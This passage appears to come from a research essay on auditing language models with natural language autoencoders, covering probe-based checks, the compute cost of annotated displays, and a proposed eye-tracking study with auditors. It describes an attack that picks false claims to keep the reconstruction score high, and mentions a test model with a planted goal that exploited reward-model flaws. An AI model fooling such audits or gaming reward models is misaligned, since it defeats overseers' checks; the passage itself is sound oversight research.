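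Dingeto proposes changing the model under study. During its training, small linear predictors extract chosen facts from its activations, and the training objective penalizes the model when they fail. In the artificial stories, a new NLA trained on such a model made no false claims about what the model had read, but it still made 706 about parts of the story that the model hadn't reached. The probes correctly gave no verdict on these, because the activation couldn't contain the answers.

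Dingeto then applied the method to Pythia-160M, using 64 chosen words. The NLA stated which words had occurred in the recent text, and new probes scored each statement. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a probe gives a true claim a higher score than a false one:

| Claims tested | Ordinary model | Model trained to keep the chosen words readable |
|---|---|---|
| Claims written by the NLA | 0.823 | 0.965 |
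| False words picked to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.508 | 0.952 |
| The same attack, with words outside the chosen set | 0.585 | 0.546 |

The middle row matters most for an auditor who has been relying on the reconstruction score. The false words in that test hardly lowered the score. Probes on the ordinary model did no better than chance at detecting them, but probes on the specially trained model still detected most of them. The last row shows that this protection covers only the words the developers chose beforehand.

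The method has other limits. Pythia-160M is much smaller than the models that companies audit. The claims were about which words had occurred in the text, so a search would have settled them. Probes would be more valuable for claims about a model's beliefs or motives, but training one requires examples with known answers. Even when a prompt states that it is a test, researchers can't label whether the model believed it.

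Developers also have to train a finished model further to add the readable facts, and the effect fades if training then continues without the predictors. After 250 such steps, the probes' AUC for the chosen words had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.84, compared with about 0.78 for the ordinary model. Applying the predictors at every tenth step preserved more of the benefit. Dingeto also found that replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, even where the probes could read the chosen facts. In the display, a probe result can therefore support a claim about what an activation stores, but never about how the model uses it.

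### What it would cost

The number of reconstructor runs for one token is

runs = R × K × (1 + a × (n + g))

where R is the number of reconstructors, K the number of sampled explanations, n the number of claims in each, g the number of groups of related claims, and a the number of alternatives tried for each claim or group. The 1 is for the unaltered explanation. With ten claims and three groups, three versions of the display would need:

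| Version | Runs per token | Runs for 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation, one reconstructor, claims covered with neutral filler | 14 | 700 |
| Five explanations, two reconstructors, neutral filler | 140 | 7,000 |
| Five explanations, two reconstructors, three false alternatives | 400 | 20,000 |

Running the reconstructor once takes roughly two-thirds of the arithmetic of generating an explanation, and far less time. The verbalizer is a full copy of the model and generates up to about 500 tokens one after another, whereas the reconstructor processes the finished text in a single pass through about two-thirds of the layers. The version that needs the least computation adds about nine explanations' worth of arithmetic to each token. The software could probably save up to half of this by reusing its work on the text before the altered claim. The most thorough version would also need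 a language model to generate 195 edits per token, which could easily take more computation than the reconstructor runs.

Steering takes a modest amount of compute. Generating 50 continuations of 60 tokens for each of three conditions takes 9,000 tokens, as many as 18 long explanations. The greater demand is on the auditor's time, because someone has to find a behaviour that would distinguish the claim from its alternative.

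Even the version that takes the least compute would be wasteful to run on every token of a long transcript, but signals that take little compute might help choose the tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests how well thirteen signals and 234 combinations of them predict whether the explanation at a token will describe the threat under audit. The test required explaining every position in the paper's transcripts, which took 4,705,657 explanations.

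Another option is to average the activations of several tokens and explain the average. Bazzani and Mossing tried this with windows of up to 256 tokens. As long as the window wasn't longer than the invented passage, it worked well for signs of fabrication, which were about equally likely to appear anywhere in the passage. It worked badly for a secret word, because the explanations mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's turn and averaging diluted it. Auditors would have to guess how widely the thing they are looking for is spread, and they would no longer know which token a claim belonged to.

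A sensible compromise is to run the least demanding version on the tokens an auditor opens, and the full set of tests only on claims about to go into a report. Šekrst and Geld's condition about stakes implies the same approach.

### A test with auditors

The studies of highlights and labels give reason to doubt that such a display would help. Researchers could test it directly by giving auditors transcripts with NLA explanations that contain planted false claims. Each auditor would read half of the explanations as plain text with an FVE, as tools show them now, and the other half in the annotated form. Some auditors would see a given explanation as plain text and others would see it annotated, so that easy explanations didn't favour either form.

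The planted claims must be plausible and reliably false. Denamganaï's procedure for editing true accounts of conversations into false ones would work here, because it includes two checks. The new words must not occur in the conversation, and a judge that has read the conversation must prefer the true account whichever one it sees first. Some readers should also rate the claims with the wrong transcript beside them. If they can still pick out the planted claims, those claims are recognizable by their style.

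This procedure only covers claims about the input. To cover claims about motives, the researchers would need test models with planted goals, like the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited known flaws in reward models. They could then change the motive given in an explanation and know that the new one was false.

Some planted claims should carry a warning label and others should not, since a real display will miss some errors. A few true claims should carry a mistaken warning. A third version, with the labels shuffled among the claims, would show how much auditors follow a label regardless of the claim it is attached to.

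The main results would be how many planted claims the auditors caught and how many true claims they wrongly rejected. The researchers would also record gaze, time, searches of the transcript, and each auditor's final verdict on the model. After they finished reading, auditors would rate their belief in every claim from 0 to 100, because rating claims while reading would make them read more carefully than usual. Plain explanations would need wide line spacing so that the eye-tracking data showed which claim an auditor was looking at.

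Finding enough participants could be difficult because few people read NLA explanations for a living. A first version of the study could recruit interpretability researchers and give them an hour to practise with the tool, but it would miss whatever habits auditors develop over months of use.

### Comparing gaze with the score

The study could also measure how far auditors' attention departs from what the score depends on. For each claim i, let dᵢ be its share of the total dwell time and sᵢ its share of the total score change. The mismatch is

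M = ½ × Σ |dᵢ − sᵢ|

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the auditor looks only at claims the score doesn't depend on. A claim counts as zero if altering it raises the score.

In the hotel example, with the independent reconstructor, the two claims about the hotel had individual drops of 0.06 and 0.02 but a joint drop of 0.20. One reasonable rule is to divide the joint drop in the same three-to-one ratio, giving 0.15 and 0.05. The other claims had drops of 0.03 and 0.02, so the total is 0.25. Suppose an auditor spends 20 seconds on the four claims:

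| Claim | Words | Dwell time | Share of dwell time | Share of score change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | 8 | 2 s | 10% | 60% | 50 |
| Lakeside Inn quotation | 10 | 5 s | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| Registered the failure | 8 | 4 s | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Does not want to disappoint | 14 | 9 s | 45% | 8% | 37 |

The differences add up to 100 percentage points, so the mismatch is 0.50.

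Some of this mismatch comes from length, because longer claims take longer to read. An auditor who spent the same time on every word would have dwell shares of 20, 25, 20 and 35 per cent. These differ from the score shares by a total of 80 points, which gives a mismatch of 0.40. Subtracting 0.40 from the auditor's actual mismatch leaves 0.10, which reflects the auditor's own choices. A negative result would mean that the auditor's attention was closer to the score than even reading would be.

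Designing a display for low mismatch would be a mistake. The auditor in the example would get a mismatch of 0 by spending 12 of the 20 seconds on the fact that the chat is about a hotel booking, which anyone can see from the transcript. The claim about the model's motive has the least support from the score and deserves the most thought. A good display might well raise the mismatch by drawing attention to claims that nobody has tested.

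The same mismatch can come from opposite kinds of reading. One auditor might spend nine seconds on the motive, decide that nothing supports it and give it a belief rating of 15. Another might spend nine seconds absorbing it and give it 90. To interpret the measure, researchers also need belief ratings for claims they know to be true or false. If auditors who look longer at planted false claims believe them less, they are probably spending the extra time checking. If they believe them more, the plain text may be persuading them, and the researchers could see whether the annotations reverse the pattern.

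Auditors should adopt the display if it helps them catch more of the planted claims, including those it fails to flag, without rejecting many more true ones. Gaze data would help explain a result, but the decision shouldn't depend on it.
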